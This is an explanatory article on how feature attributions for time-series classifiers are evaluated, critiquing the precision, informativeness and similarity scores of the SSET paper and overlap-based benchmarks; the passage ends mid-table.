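# Measuring the quality of feature attributions for time-series models: precision, informativeness and similarity

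## Feature attributions for time series and why they are hard to check

A feature attribution is a table of scores showing how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. When the input is a time series, such as a heartbeat trace, the vibration of a bearing or the power consumption of a house, the table holds one score for each time step in each channel, and software usually draws it as a heatmap over the curve. Demand for these tables comes from hospitals, factories and other places where people must act on the output of neural networks whose reasons they cannot inspect. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, dates the rise of this research to about 2019.

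An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions. Explainers return a full table whether or not its scores are right, and two explainers can return different tables for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to evaluate the tables. Three common criteria are precision, informativeness and similarity. Precision is the share of the highlighted inputs that falls inside a region already known to matter. Informativeness is the effect on the prediction of masking either the highlighted inputs or all the others. Similarity is how close an attribution is to a reference, which may be an expert's annotation, another explainer's output or the attribution for a nearby series. Researchers also use all three words in other senses, so results from different papers are easy to confuse.

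### From a series to a table of scores

A series with T time steps and D channels is a grid of T × D numbers. A classifier F turns the grid into one probability for each class, and the probabilities sum to 1. *TIMING* (2025), a paper on gradient-based attribution for time series, represents an attribution as a T × D matrix. The entry at step t and channel d is the contribution of that input number to the probability of the class the model ranks highest. Most of the tests in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) use synthetic series with 50 steps and 50 channels, and even at that size an attribution needs 2,500 scores.

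Some explainers give signed scores, which are positive if the input raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. Others give only the size of the effect. This changes how inputs rank, since a time step that strongly lowered the probability comes near the top by unsigned score but at the bottom by signed score. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) compresses the matrix by averaging over time to get one score per channel, or over channels to get one score per time step. For a forecasting model, which returns future values instead of a class, the matrix has past lags on one axis and forecast horizons on the other, as in *NVExplain* (2026).

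All of these tables concern single predictions. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that scores of this kind cannot describe a model's behaviour in general.

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, makes the later arithmetic easy to follow. The series has one channel and ten steps. It is 0 everywhere except at steps 4 to 7, where it is 1, and this bump is what the makers of the data put there to determine the label. The model returns

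p = 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5)

as its probability that the series contains a bump. Here x4 and x5 are both 1, so p = 0.9. Three explanations of that prediction compete, each marking some steps with a 1 and the rest with a 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
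| Explanation B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bump is four steps long, but the formula uses only two of them. Steps 6 and 7 are part of the pattern in the data but have no effect on p.

### The explainers

The simplest explainer takes the gradient, the rate at which the class probability changes when an input changes slightly. In the ten-step model the gradient is 0.4 at steps 4 and 5 and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is misleading where a model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The input therefore gets an attribution of 0 at x = 2, even though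 it caused the whole rise in the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline input x′ and accumulates the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the example, with a baseline of ten zeros, the method gives 0.4 each to steps 4 and 5. Their sum, 0.8, equals the model's output of 0.9 minus its output of 0.1 for the baseline.

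Occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, replaces one or more consecutive time steps with a baseline value and records the change in the model's output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the series, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, often a linear regression, to the results. It uses the simple model's coefficients as attribution scores.

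SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. In its basic form, it switches the inputs one by one from their baseline values to their real ones, credits each input with the resulting change in the model's output, and averages the credit over all possible orders. The computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so people who apply SHAP to long series often group consecutive steps into segments and give each segment one score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight segmentation algorithms and finds that equal-length segments beat most of the more elaborate ones, which suggests that the choice of segmentation may matter less than one would expect.

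Finally, learned-mask methods treat attribution as an optimisation problem. PERT, one of the explainers in the review by Theissler and colleagues, takes background series from the data and learns how far it can perturb each time step without changing the prediction, while keeping the number of perturbed points small.

These methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole change. The Shapley scheme switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second switch is made, and each input is switched second in one of the two orders,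 so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Attributions are hard to check partly because "good explanation" has meant several things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, distinguished two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is how reasonable the attribution looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the ten-step example, a person who sees only the curve would probably prefer B because it covers the whole bump, even though A matches the formula better.

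Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of how the model reached it. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

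Usefulness to a reader is a third property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

The opposite can also happen, and this has been tested on time series. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves of 200 steps, each a random walk with a 30-step peak or valley added. A heatmap marked the peak or valley. The participants had to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign, first in 20 trials with feedback and then in 20 without. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of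 the true region. Mean accuracy in the trials without feedback was 69.0 per cent with a perfectly placed heatmap and fell to 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent as the overlap shrank, where guessing gives 50. The difference between full and 85 per cent overlap was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Marking the region more accurately did help people, but even with perfect heatmaps many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 in that group could afterwards name the pattern that separated the classes. One reason may be that the heatmap showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley lay there, so people still had to read the curve. The study used a rule set by the researchers instead of a trained model, and one artificial pattern supports only limited conclusions about engineers or cardiologists. But it does show that a high score for faithfulness does not guarantee an explanation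 that people can use.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly either. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess the faithfulness of language-model explanations through proxies that rest on different assumptions, that the conclusions vary with the task and the model, and that the validation problem remains open. Precision and informativeness are proxies of this kind.

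### Why a series is harder to check than an image

With images, a person can at least catch gross errors. Theissler and colleagues point out that if a model labels a picture "rooster" and the heatmap highlights the comb, the explanation makes immediate sense. A stretch of a sensor curve, by contrast, often means nothing without domain knowledge. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, add that even domain experts struggle to judge explanations of time series by eye, so they recommend quantitative tests. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, note that an expert cannot easily tell whether a heatmap reflects the model's reasoning, or whether it covers the features in the data that really separate the classes. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) still lists readers' understanding of time series as an open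 challenge and calls for user studies.

Inspection has a different limit in domains where experts read curves fluently, especially cardiology. Theissler and colleagues report a study in which two doctors assessed the segments highlighted by a classifier's attention mechanism (a part of the network that weights its own inputs). On electrocardiograms, the doctors found the highlights medically insignificant because they never covered entire intervals. On a second dataset, they accepted about half of the explanations as medically correct. The doctors were judging plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness to the classifier. The classifier may well have relied on half an interval that no cardiologist would single out, in which case the highlight the doctors rejected was faithful.

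A second difficulty is that neighbouring steps carry much the same information. Theissler and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP assume features are independent, which adjacent observations in a series are not. Changing the model in the ten-step example to p = 0.1 + 0.4(x6 + x7) leaves its probabilities exactly the same on every series in which steps 4 to 7 rise and fall together, yet a faithful attribution for the new model marks steps 6 and 7 and leaves out 4 and 5. Neither the data nor the model's accuracy on such data can therefore show which steps an attribution should mark.

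Adjacent pixels resemble each other too, but they form objects that a viewer can name, whereas a single reading in a time series can't be identified on its own. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height but mean different things to a cardiologist because they belong to different waves. The paper therefore scores named regions of the beat rather than single time steps.

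The third difficulty is choosing a value to stand in for a missing input. To say that an input mattered is to compare the prediction with what it would have been without that input, so nearly every explainer and every masking test needs a replacement value. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black image, on which a network's prediction is close to neutral. Time series have no equally convenient replacement. Zero may be an ordinary reading, such as a temperature of 0 °C, or it may change the class by itself, as in an electrocardiogram, where a flat line signals an emergency. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* calls the all-zero series the default choice in most explanation frameworks but also an unrealistic sample. Menadjiev and colleagues go further and argue that the replacement, whether a flat line, noise or a surrogate with a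 matching spectrum, frequently dominates the resulting explanation. They are promoting an alternative, a generator that produces realistic replacements, but their criticism does not depend on it.

On the ten-step series, integrated gradients give different attributions depending on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, steps 4 and 5 get 0.4 each. With a baseline of ones, every step gets 0, because the series and the baseline have the same values at steps 4 and 5 and the model returns 0.9 for both inputs. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, and nothing in the model makes one baseline more correct than the other.

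Researchers face the same choice when they test an attribution by masking, with the added risk of distribution shift, because the masked series may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem with images and could not devise an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the explainer. They turned to axioms instead, but most researchers working on time series have continued to use empirical tests.

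## Precision, informativeness and similarity in one experiment

In *SSET*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2024) scored four explainers on precision, informativeness and similarity, giving each explainer one number per criterion on each dataset. They compared their own explainer, SSET ("swapping–sliding explanation"), with LIME, integrated gradients and Dynamask, a learned-mask method. They use all three criterion names in unusual senses, and several of their results are due more to the set-up of the comparison than to the quality of the explanations.

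### The data and the classifier

The task is affect detection, inferring from body sensors whether a person is, for instance, stressed or amused. Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) released one of the datasets, WESAD, because researchers had no standard data for detecting stress with wearable sensors. Its 15 participants watched funny videos, gave a speech to a panel and did mental arithmetic, meditated, or sat, stood or read. Eight channels recorded their movement on three axes, breathing, heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and temperature. The other dataset, MAHNOB-HCI, contains recordings of people watching video clips. Fouladgar and colleagues used seven of its channels and three of its emotional states: amusement, happiness and surprise.

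They reduced both datasets to ten readings a second, rescaled every channel to between 0 and 1, and cut the recordings into three-second windows. Each input is therefore a grid of 30 time steps by eight channels for WESAD (240 readings) and 30 by seven for MAHNOB-HCI (210 readings).

The classifier is CN-Waterfall, a convolutional network that Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2021), in *CN-waterfall*, had designed for these two datasets. It processes each channel separately, then merges correlated channels in stages and the remaining channels all at once, and outputs a probability for each emotional state. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent on WESAD and 98.7 per cent on MAHNOB-HCI. These figures may be somewhat too high, because neighbouring windows overlap and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Neither dataset has a known region that a correct attribution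 should mark.

### Swapping, then sliding

SSET starts from a window that the classifier has assigned to some class, and samples ten neighbours, which are nearby windows from other classes in the training data. Then it takes one channel of the original window at a time and overwrites all 30 steps with the same channel from a neighbour. If the probability of the original class falls to 0.5 or below, the channel counts as important. If no neighbour lowers the probability that far, SSET searches farther from the original window, and if no single channel is enough, it tries pairs.

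The second stage looks for the important time steps. SSET slides a short section, initially three steps long, along each important channel and replaces only the values inside it with the neighbour's. A position counts as important if the probability falls to 0.5 or below. If there are no such positions, SSET lengthens the section and searches again.

The step at the centre of an important section receives the score

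I = min(drop + 0.1 × e^(−w/T), 1)

where drop is the fall in probability, w is the length of the section and T is the number of steps in the series. The second term gives a small bonus to short sections. The other steps in the section receive 0.9 of that score. A step that belongs to several important sections keeps its highest score, and everything else gets 0.

The ten-step series from the previous section, with its bump at steps 4 to 7 and its model p = 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5), shows how this works. Let the neighbour be a series of ten zeros. Swapping in the whole channel lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, so the channel is important. A three-step section centred on step 4 or step 5 covers both of the inputs that the model uses, and the drop is 0.8. Centred on step 3 or step 6, it covers only one of them, but p still falls to 0.5, which is just enough. The resulting attribution is:

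| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSET score | 0 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap correctly gives the highest scores to the two inputs that matter. But it also colours steps 2, 3, 6 and 7, none of which affects p, and it scores steps 3 and 6 close to the maximum. This blur comes from the width of the section.

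SSET takes its replacement values from real recordings, so nobody has to decide whether a flat line or noise is the better stand-in for a missing signal. Fouladgar and colleagues overstate this advantage when they claim that it guarantees realistic altered series. Each piece is real, but splicing a second of one person's skin temperature under stress into another person's recording of amusement may produce jumps and combinations of channels that were absent from the classifier's training data.

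### The definitions and the results

In this paper, precision is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the classifier receives the altered series instead of the original. A plainer name is prediction drop, and a larger drop is better. Informativeness is the length of the smallest sub-sequence that produces the greatest drop. Shorter is better, on the reasoning that a reader has less to take in. Similarity, or series distance, is the Euclidean distance between the altered series and the original, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every reading. Lower is better, because a high "similarity" score means that the two series are less similar.

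The researchers picked 200 test windows from each dataset and averaged the three scores. Informativeness came out the same on both datasets, so it needs only one column:

| Explainer | Precision (prediction drop), WESAD | Precision (prediction drop), MAHNOB-HCI | Similarity (series distance), WESAD | Similarity (series distance), MAHNOB-HCI | Informativeness (steps), both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
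| SSET | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.02 | 3.18 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.46 | 2.23 | 30 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15.49 | 16.51 | 30 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 30 |

Fouladgar and colleagues conclude that SSET is the best of the four on precision and informativeness, with some loss of similarity. It is also much slower, taking about three hours on WESAD, compared with about one minute for LIME or integrated gradients.

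### Why SSET wins on precision

Measuring a prediction drop requires an altered series, and the four explainers alter series in different ways and for different purposes. SSET searches for a change that lowers the probability. LIME makes random copies, 50 of them here, to fit its linear model. Integrated gradients run the classifier at ten points between the series and a baseline, which in this experiment is the average of the training data. Dynamask blends each reading with a moving average. Fouladgar and colleagues do not describe a common procedure for turning the four attributions into altered series, and they explain LIME's low precision by its "blind" perturbations. They therefore seem to have measured the drop on the series that each method generates while computing its attributions. If so, LIME's 0.03 is the average effect of random changes and does not measure whether the steps that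 LIME scored highest mattered to the classifier. A fairer comparison would have replaced each explainer's top-scored steps in the same way and measured the drop.

SSET also has an advantage because it searches for the same result that the researchers then grade it on. It keeps trying neighbours, channels and section lengths until the probability falls to 0.5 or below. None of the other three methods does this. LIME had a further handicap, because 50 copies are too few to determine a separate coefficient for each of 240 readings.

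SSET's precision is oddly low. If every search succeeded, the probability after the change was at most 0.5 in every case. A mean drop of 0.1 would then put the mean probability before the change at 0.6 or less, and on MAHNOB-HCI at 0.57 or less. That is hard to believe for a classifier with about 99% accuracy. The paper's examples also show much larger drops. The researchers report a drop of 0.8 for one WESAD window and importance scores above 0.9 for two others. Since the bonus for short sections is never more than 0.1, the drops for those two must also have been above 0.8. Perhaps most searches failed and were averaged in as zeros, or the average covers every position of the sliding section, including the many that had no effect. The paper doesn't explain the low precision and notes only that a threshold below 0.5 would have raised it.

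### Nine steps against thirty

The informativeness values of 30 for LIME, integrated gradients and Dynamask were fixed before the experiment began, because these methods score every step, the windows have 30 steps, and the researchers counted every step. They counted all 30 for LIME too, although they observe that nearly all its scores are close to 0, which would normally mean that it marked almost nothing. Any cut-off, such as counting only the five highest scores, would have changed the result.

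SSET's 9 also needs careful interpretation, because it appears to be the length of the sliding section, not the number of steps marked in the finished heatmap. The most common section length was 11 steps on WESAD and 8 on MAHNOB-HCI, which fits an average of about 9. The paper's three heatmaps mark many more steps. One marks steps 7 to 29 of an accelerometer channel, or 23 of the 30 steps. Another marks 24 steps of a heart channel, and the third marks 23 steps in each of two channels. In the ten-step example, too, the section is three steps long but the heatmap marks six. If the criterion is meant to measure how much a reader has to take in, the number of marked steps is the relevant count, and by that count SSET's lead over the other explainers shrinks considerably, at least in the cases that the researchers chose to show.

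They also dismiss the heatmaps of LIME and integrated gradients as uninformative because the scores are so close to 0. They object partly that the integrated gradients scores spread over every channel and step, which is reasonable. But small scores alone don't make a heatmap uninformative, since multiplying every score by 100 would darken the heatmap without changing which step ranks first. The same group had already noticed the small scores of both explainers on CN-Waterfall in an earlier paper, *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Framling, 2022). They suggested there that the small scale might explain why those attributions changed so little from one series to the next.

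### The best similarity belongs to a method that failed

Dynamask has the lowest series distance and a prediction drop of zero on both datasets. Its mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each reading, and an optimiser is supposed to push these numbers towards 1 for important readings and towards 0 for the rest. Here the mask stayed at about 0.5, its starting value, almost everywhere. The SSET researchers attribute this to the classifier, whose gradients were too close to 0 to guide the optimiser. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), who introduced Dynamask in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, treat 0.5 as the most ambiguous value because it leaves open whether the reading matters. They obtained far more decisive masks on other models, so the failure may be specific to this classifier or these settings.

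When every mask value is 0.5, the altered series lies halfway between the original and its moving average. This barely changes a smooth signal, so the distance is only 0.39. An explainer that left the series unchanged would do even better, with a distance of 0.

LIME's distances also look too large. Two series of 240 readings between 0 and 1 can be at most √240, or 15.49, apart, and only if every reading changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. LIME's average on WESAD is exactly 15.49. For 210 readings the limit is 14.49, but LIME's average on MAHNOB-HCI is 16.51. Either LIME's random copies contained readings far outside the range of the sensors, or the researchers computed its distances on a different scale from the one they describe. In the first case, the classifier was receiving series unlike anything in its training data. In the second, the figures in the distance columns are not comparable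 with each other.

For SSET on MAHNOB-HCI, the paper gives a mean distance of 31.8 in its text but 3.18 in its table. The same arithmetic rules out 31.8, because SSET only copies values from real recordings, so the table must be right. Even 3.18 is a little too high for the procedure described. If the altered sections average nine steps in a single channel, the mean distance cannot be much above √9, or 3, however large the changes in the readings. Some windows needed two channels, which raises the limit, but most needed only one. The researchers may have measured the distance after swapping the whole channel, before the sliding stage.

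### The three scores on a case with a known answer

None of these difficulties arises in the ten-step example, where we know the model's formula and can test every explanation the same way. For each of the three explanations, we set the marked steps to 0 and count them as the explanation's size.

| Explanation | p after replacement | Prediction drop | Size | Series distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
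| A (steps 4, 5) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B (steps 4–7) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| C (steps 1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

A and B have the same prediction drop because the two extra steps in B have no effect on the model. Size distinguishes A from B, but A and C tie on size. Both scores are therefore needed to identify A as the explanation that matches the formula.

C has the best series distance, although it is the worst of the three explanations. It misses step 5, and it marks step 1, where the series is already 0, so replacing that step adds no distance. Both mistakes lower the distance. An explanation that marked only steps 9 and 10 would have a perfect distance of 0 and a drop of 0, much like Dynamask in the experiment.

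### Series distance in counterfactual explanation

The criterion makes more sense for counterfactual explanations, where it originated. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that the model assigns to a different class, so it shows what would have had to be different. A patient learns more from being told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed a risk prediction than from being given a completely different medical record. Small changes are therefore preferable, provided that they change the class.

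For similarity, the SSET paper cites Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), who trained a network called SPARCE to produce counterfactuals in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series*. They measure similarity as the average absolute change per reading. They define precision as the distance between the classifier's output for the altered series and the target class, so lower is better, the opposite of precision in the SSET paper. They also report sparsity, the share of readings changed.

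They added sparsity because they did not trust distance alone. One of their datasets records the arm movements of healthy people and patients as they catch a ball. On it, the rival method CounteRGAN had a precision of 0.00 and a similarity of 0.12, and SPARCE had a precision of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.09. The results are close, but CounteRGAN altered every reading it was free to alter, while SPARCE altered only 27 per cent of them. Altering every reading gives a reader little to act on, because it amounts to advice to move every part of the arm slightly differently at every moment.

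Euclidean distance, the version used in *SSET*, favours such diffuse changes even more. Changing one reading by 1 and changing ten readings by 0.1 each both give a total absolute change of 1, but the Euclidean distance is 1 for the single change and only about 0.32 for the ten small ones. An attribution is supposed to identify a few places in the series, so a score that favours diffuse changes conflicts with that purpose.

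Distance can still break ties between altered series that have the same effect on the prediction. That condition would have excluded Dynamask from the comparison and C from the ten-step example. Comparing the distances of the remaining two, A (1.41) and B (2), would then have selected the right explanation.

### The same words in other papers

*SSET* also cites Crabbé and van der Schaar for its definition of precision, but they use the word differently. In their experiments with known answers, precision is the share of highlighted inputs that really matter, summarised as the area under a curve. *CGS-Mask* (2023), a paper on a related masking method, follows this definition. Elsewhere, Crabbé and van der Schaar use precision for the error that a user will accept between the original prediction and the prediction after masking. The closest they come to measuring a prediction drop is a test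 on hospital records, in which they replaced the most important observations with the patient's average and measured how far the prediction shifted, but they do not call this shift precision.

Their paper also includes a measure similar to informativeness, called mask information. It sums −ln(1 − m) over a region, where m is the mask's score for each reading, so it grows as those scores rise. It can be computed without altering the series. The meaning of similarity varies even within one research group. In their 2022 paper, Fouladgar and colleagues started from the hypothesis that close series with the same label should receive similar explanations, so similarity there compares two attributions rather than two series.

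| Word | What the number measures | Better when | Where | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the highlighted inputs that lies in a region known to matter | Higher | Crabbé and van der Schaar; *CGS-Mask* | Overlap precision |
| Precision | Fall in the probability of the predicted class after a change to the series | Higher | Fouladgar and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction drop |
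| Precision | Distance between the output for the altered series and the desired class | Lower | Lang and colleagues | Target-class error |
| Precision | Accepted error between the original and the masked prediction | Set by the user | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Error tolerance |
| Informativeness | Effect on the prediction of masking the highlighted inputs, or all the others | Large for the highlighted inputs, small for the others | Common usage | Deletion and retention tests |
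| Informativeness | Length of the smallest sub-sequence that causes the greatest drop | Lower | Fouladgar and colleagues, 2024 | Explanation size |
| Information | Sum of −ln(1 − m) over a region known to matter | Higher | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Mask information |
| Similarity | Distance between the original series and the altered one | Lower | Fouladgar and colleagues, 2024; Lang and colleagues | Series distance |
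| Similarity | Closeness of the explanations for two close series with the same label | Closer | Fouladgar and colleagues, 2022 | Stability |
| Similarity | Closeness of an attribution to an expert's annotation or another explainer's output | Closer | Common usage | Agreement with a reference explanation |

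## The case for precision: checking the highlighted region against a known one

Fouladgar and colleagues could not say which of their four heatmaps was right, because nobody knows which readings a stress classifier ought to use. Researchers who favour overlap precision see this as the main obstacle to evaluating explainers. They hold that an explainer can be shown to be wrong only by comparing it with a known answer. Real recordings rarely come with one, so they build synthetic series. They generate background noise, plant a signal at time steps and channels of their choice, train a model until it classifies new series almost perfectly, and measure how much of each heatmap falls in the planted region.

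Ismail and colleagues check the highlighted region against a known one because people can't judge time-series heatmaps by eye and because masking tests, the main alternative, are exposed to distribution shift. Counting the overlap between the two regions avoids that problem because it doesn't alter the series. Later researchers have reused the datasets that Ismail and colleagues built with planted regions.

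Precision gives firmer evidence than recall of whether a heatmap is right. A model may not need every planted input, so a heatmap that misses some of them could still be accurate. But if the background is independent noise, it has no connection with the label. A model can't use it to classify new series correctly, so a heatmap that highlights it is almost certainly wrong.

### Counting the hits

For a heatmap that simply marks some inputs and leaves out the rest, the definitions are:

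precision = marked inputs inside the planted region ÷ all marked inputs

recall = marked inputs inside the planted region ÷ all planted inputs

In the ten-step example the planted region is the bump at steps 4 to 7.

| Explanation | Steps marked | Of these, planted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steps 4, 5) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B (steps 4–7) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C (steps 1, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

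C comes last, as it should. B beats A, although the two steps that A leaves out are steps the model ignores.

Precision should be reported with recall because an explainer can raise its precision by marking very few steps. Marking step 4 alone gives a precision of 1. Marking all ten steps gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.4, the planted region's share of the series. An explainer that marked steps at random would also average 0.4, so that score is no better than chance here, though it would be well above chance on a dataset where the signal fills 5 per cent of the grid.

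### Graded heatmaps

Most explainers return graded scores instead of marks, and researchers handle them in several ways. SSET's heatmap for the ten-step series is a convenient test case. Steps 2 to 7 have scores of 0.43, 0.79, 0.87, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.43, and all other steps have a score of 0.

Two measures come from *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023), a benchmarking tool that uses the term "reliability" for the whole criterion. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies inside the planted region. Relevance rank accuracy is the number of planted inputs among the K highest-scored inputs, divided by the size of the region. The natural choice for K is the size of the region, here four. The top four steps are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three of them are planted.

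Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, count every input at or above a threshold as marked, and compute precision and recall. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each. The area under the precision curve is AUP, and the area under the recall curve is AUR. A third measure, AUPRC (AUPR in some papers), is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

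| Measure | Calculation for the SSET heatmap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | 2.96 ÷ 4.18 | 0.71 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| AUP | Precision is 0.67 for thresholds up to 0.49, then 0.75 up to 0.9, then 1 | 0.73 |
| AUR | Average of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.49 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67 | 0.85 |

AUR is the average rescaled score in the planted region, because a planted input with a rescaled score of 0.6 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.6 and so adds 0.6 to the total. Researchers usually describe AUR as the portion of the important inputs that the explainer found, which is misleading because AUR also depends on how spread out the scores are. Squaring every score in the SSET heatmap doesn't change the order of the steps, so AUPRC stays at 0.85, but AUR falls to 0.76. AUP and mass accuracy also depend on the spread of the scores,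 while AUPRC and rank accuracy depend only on their order.

Ismail and colleagues report areas with the same names but calculate them differently. They noticed that scores fall off exponentially with rank, so that two neighbours in the ranking can have very different scores. They therefore mark the top inputs that together hold a given percentage of the total score, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and weight each input by its score:

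weighted precision = score of marked planted inputs ÷ score of all marked inputs

weighted recall = score of marked planted inputs ÷ score of all planted inputs

The weighting makes sense for precision, since a high score in the wrong place is a worse mistake than a low one. But it makes recall too lenient, because an input the explainer misses has a low score and so hardly counts. In the ten-step example, A gives steps 6 and 7 a score of 0, so its weighted recall is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, instead of 0.5. Even C gets a weighted recall of 1. An AUR from this benchmark is therefore not comparable with an AUR from Crabbé and van der Schaar or from the many papers that follow them.

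### Right time, wrong channel

Ismail and colleagues' benchmark combines ten planted layouts with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets, in which each series is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 channels. The backgrounds include Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. In most layouts, the researchers add 1 to every planted reading for the positive class and subtract 1 for the negative class. The planted region may be a large box covering more than 35 per cent of the grid or a small one covering less than 10 per cent, and it may stay in the middle or move from series to series. In the "rare time" and "rare feature" layouts, which imitate anomalies, it covers less than 5 per cent. In two other layouts, the label depends on the signal's position rather than its sign.

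They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and keeps a running memory; a variant of it with attention to earlier inputs; a temporal convolutional network (TCN); and a Transformer. They applied ten explainers to these networks, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and a sampled version of Shapley values, and used a random ranking as a control. They report results only for networks that classified more than 95 per cent of the series correctly, so that a bad heatmap could not be due to a network's failure to learn the task.

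Most combinations of network and explainer did badly. No explainer stood out, and the choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer did. On the LSTM, masking the explainers' highest-ranked inputs lowered accuracy much as masking random inputs did. A steep fall in accuracy also did not indicate high precision.

Ismail and colleagues score time and channels separately. They count a step as informative if any of its channels carries signal, and a channel as informative if it carries signal at any step. Explainers did much better on time than on channels, because they found the steps where the signal was but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps, regardless of the values there. If the signal occupies 5 of 50 channels, a heatmap that highlights all 50 at exactly the right steps has perfect precision on the time axis but an overall precision of 0.1.

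The same explainers worked better when Ismail and colleagues treated the grid as an image and gave it to an ordinary image network, and also when the series had a single channel. They reshaped pictures of handwritten digits into series of 784 steps by one channel, 392 by two, and 28 by 28. A TCN's heatmaps were legible for the one-channel version and harder to read for the other two. The researchers conclude that explainers fail when a network handles time and channels as separate dimensions, but leave the mathematical reason open.

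### Temporal saliency rescaling

Explainers could already find the right time steps, so Ismail and colleagues proposed looking for the channels separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), can be added to any explainer. It sets all channels at one time step to zero, runs the explainer again, and sums how much each score in the whole table has changed to get that step's time score. For steps whose time score exceeds a threshold, TSR then masks one channel at a time and calculates a channel score in the same way. The final attribution for an input is the product of its time score and its channel score.

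The following results are for a TCN. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the series.

| Explainer | AUP, Middle Box | AUPR, Middle Box | AUP, Moving Box | AUPR, Moving Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
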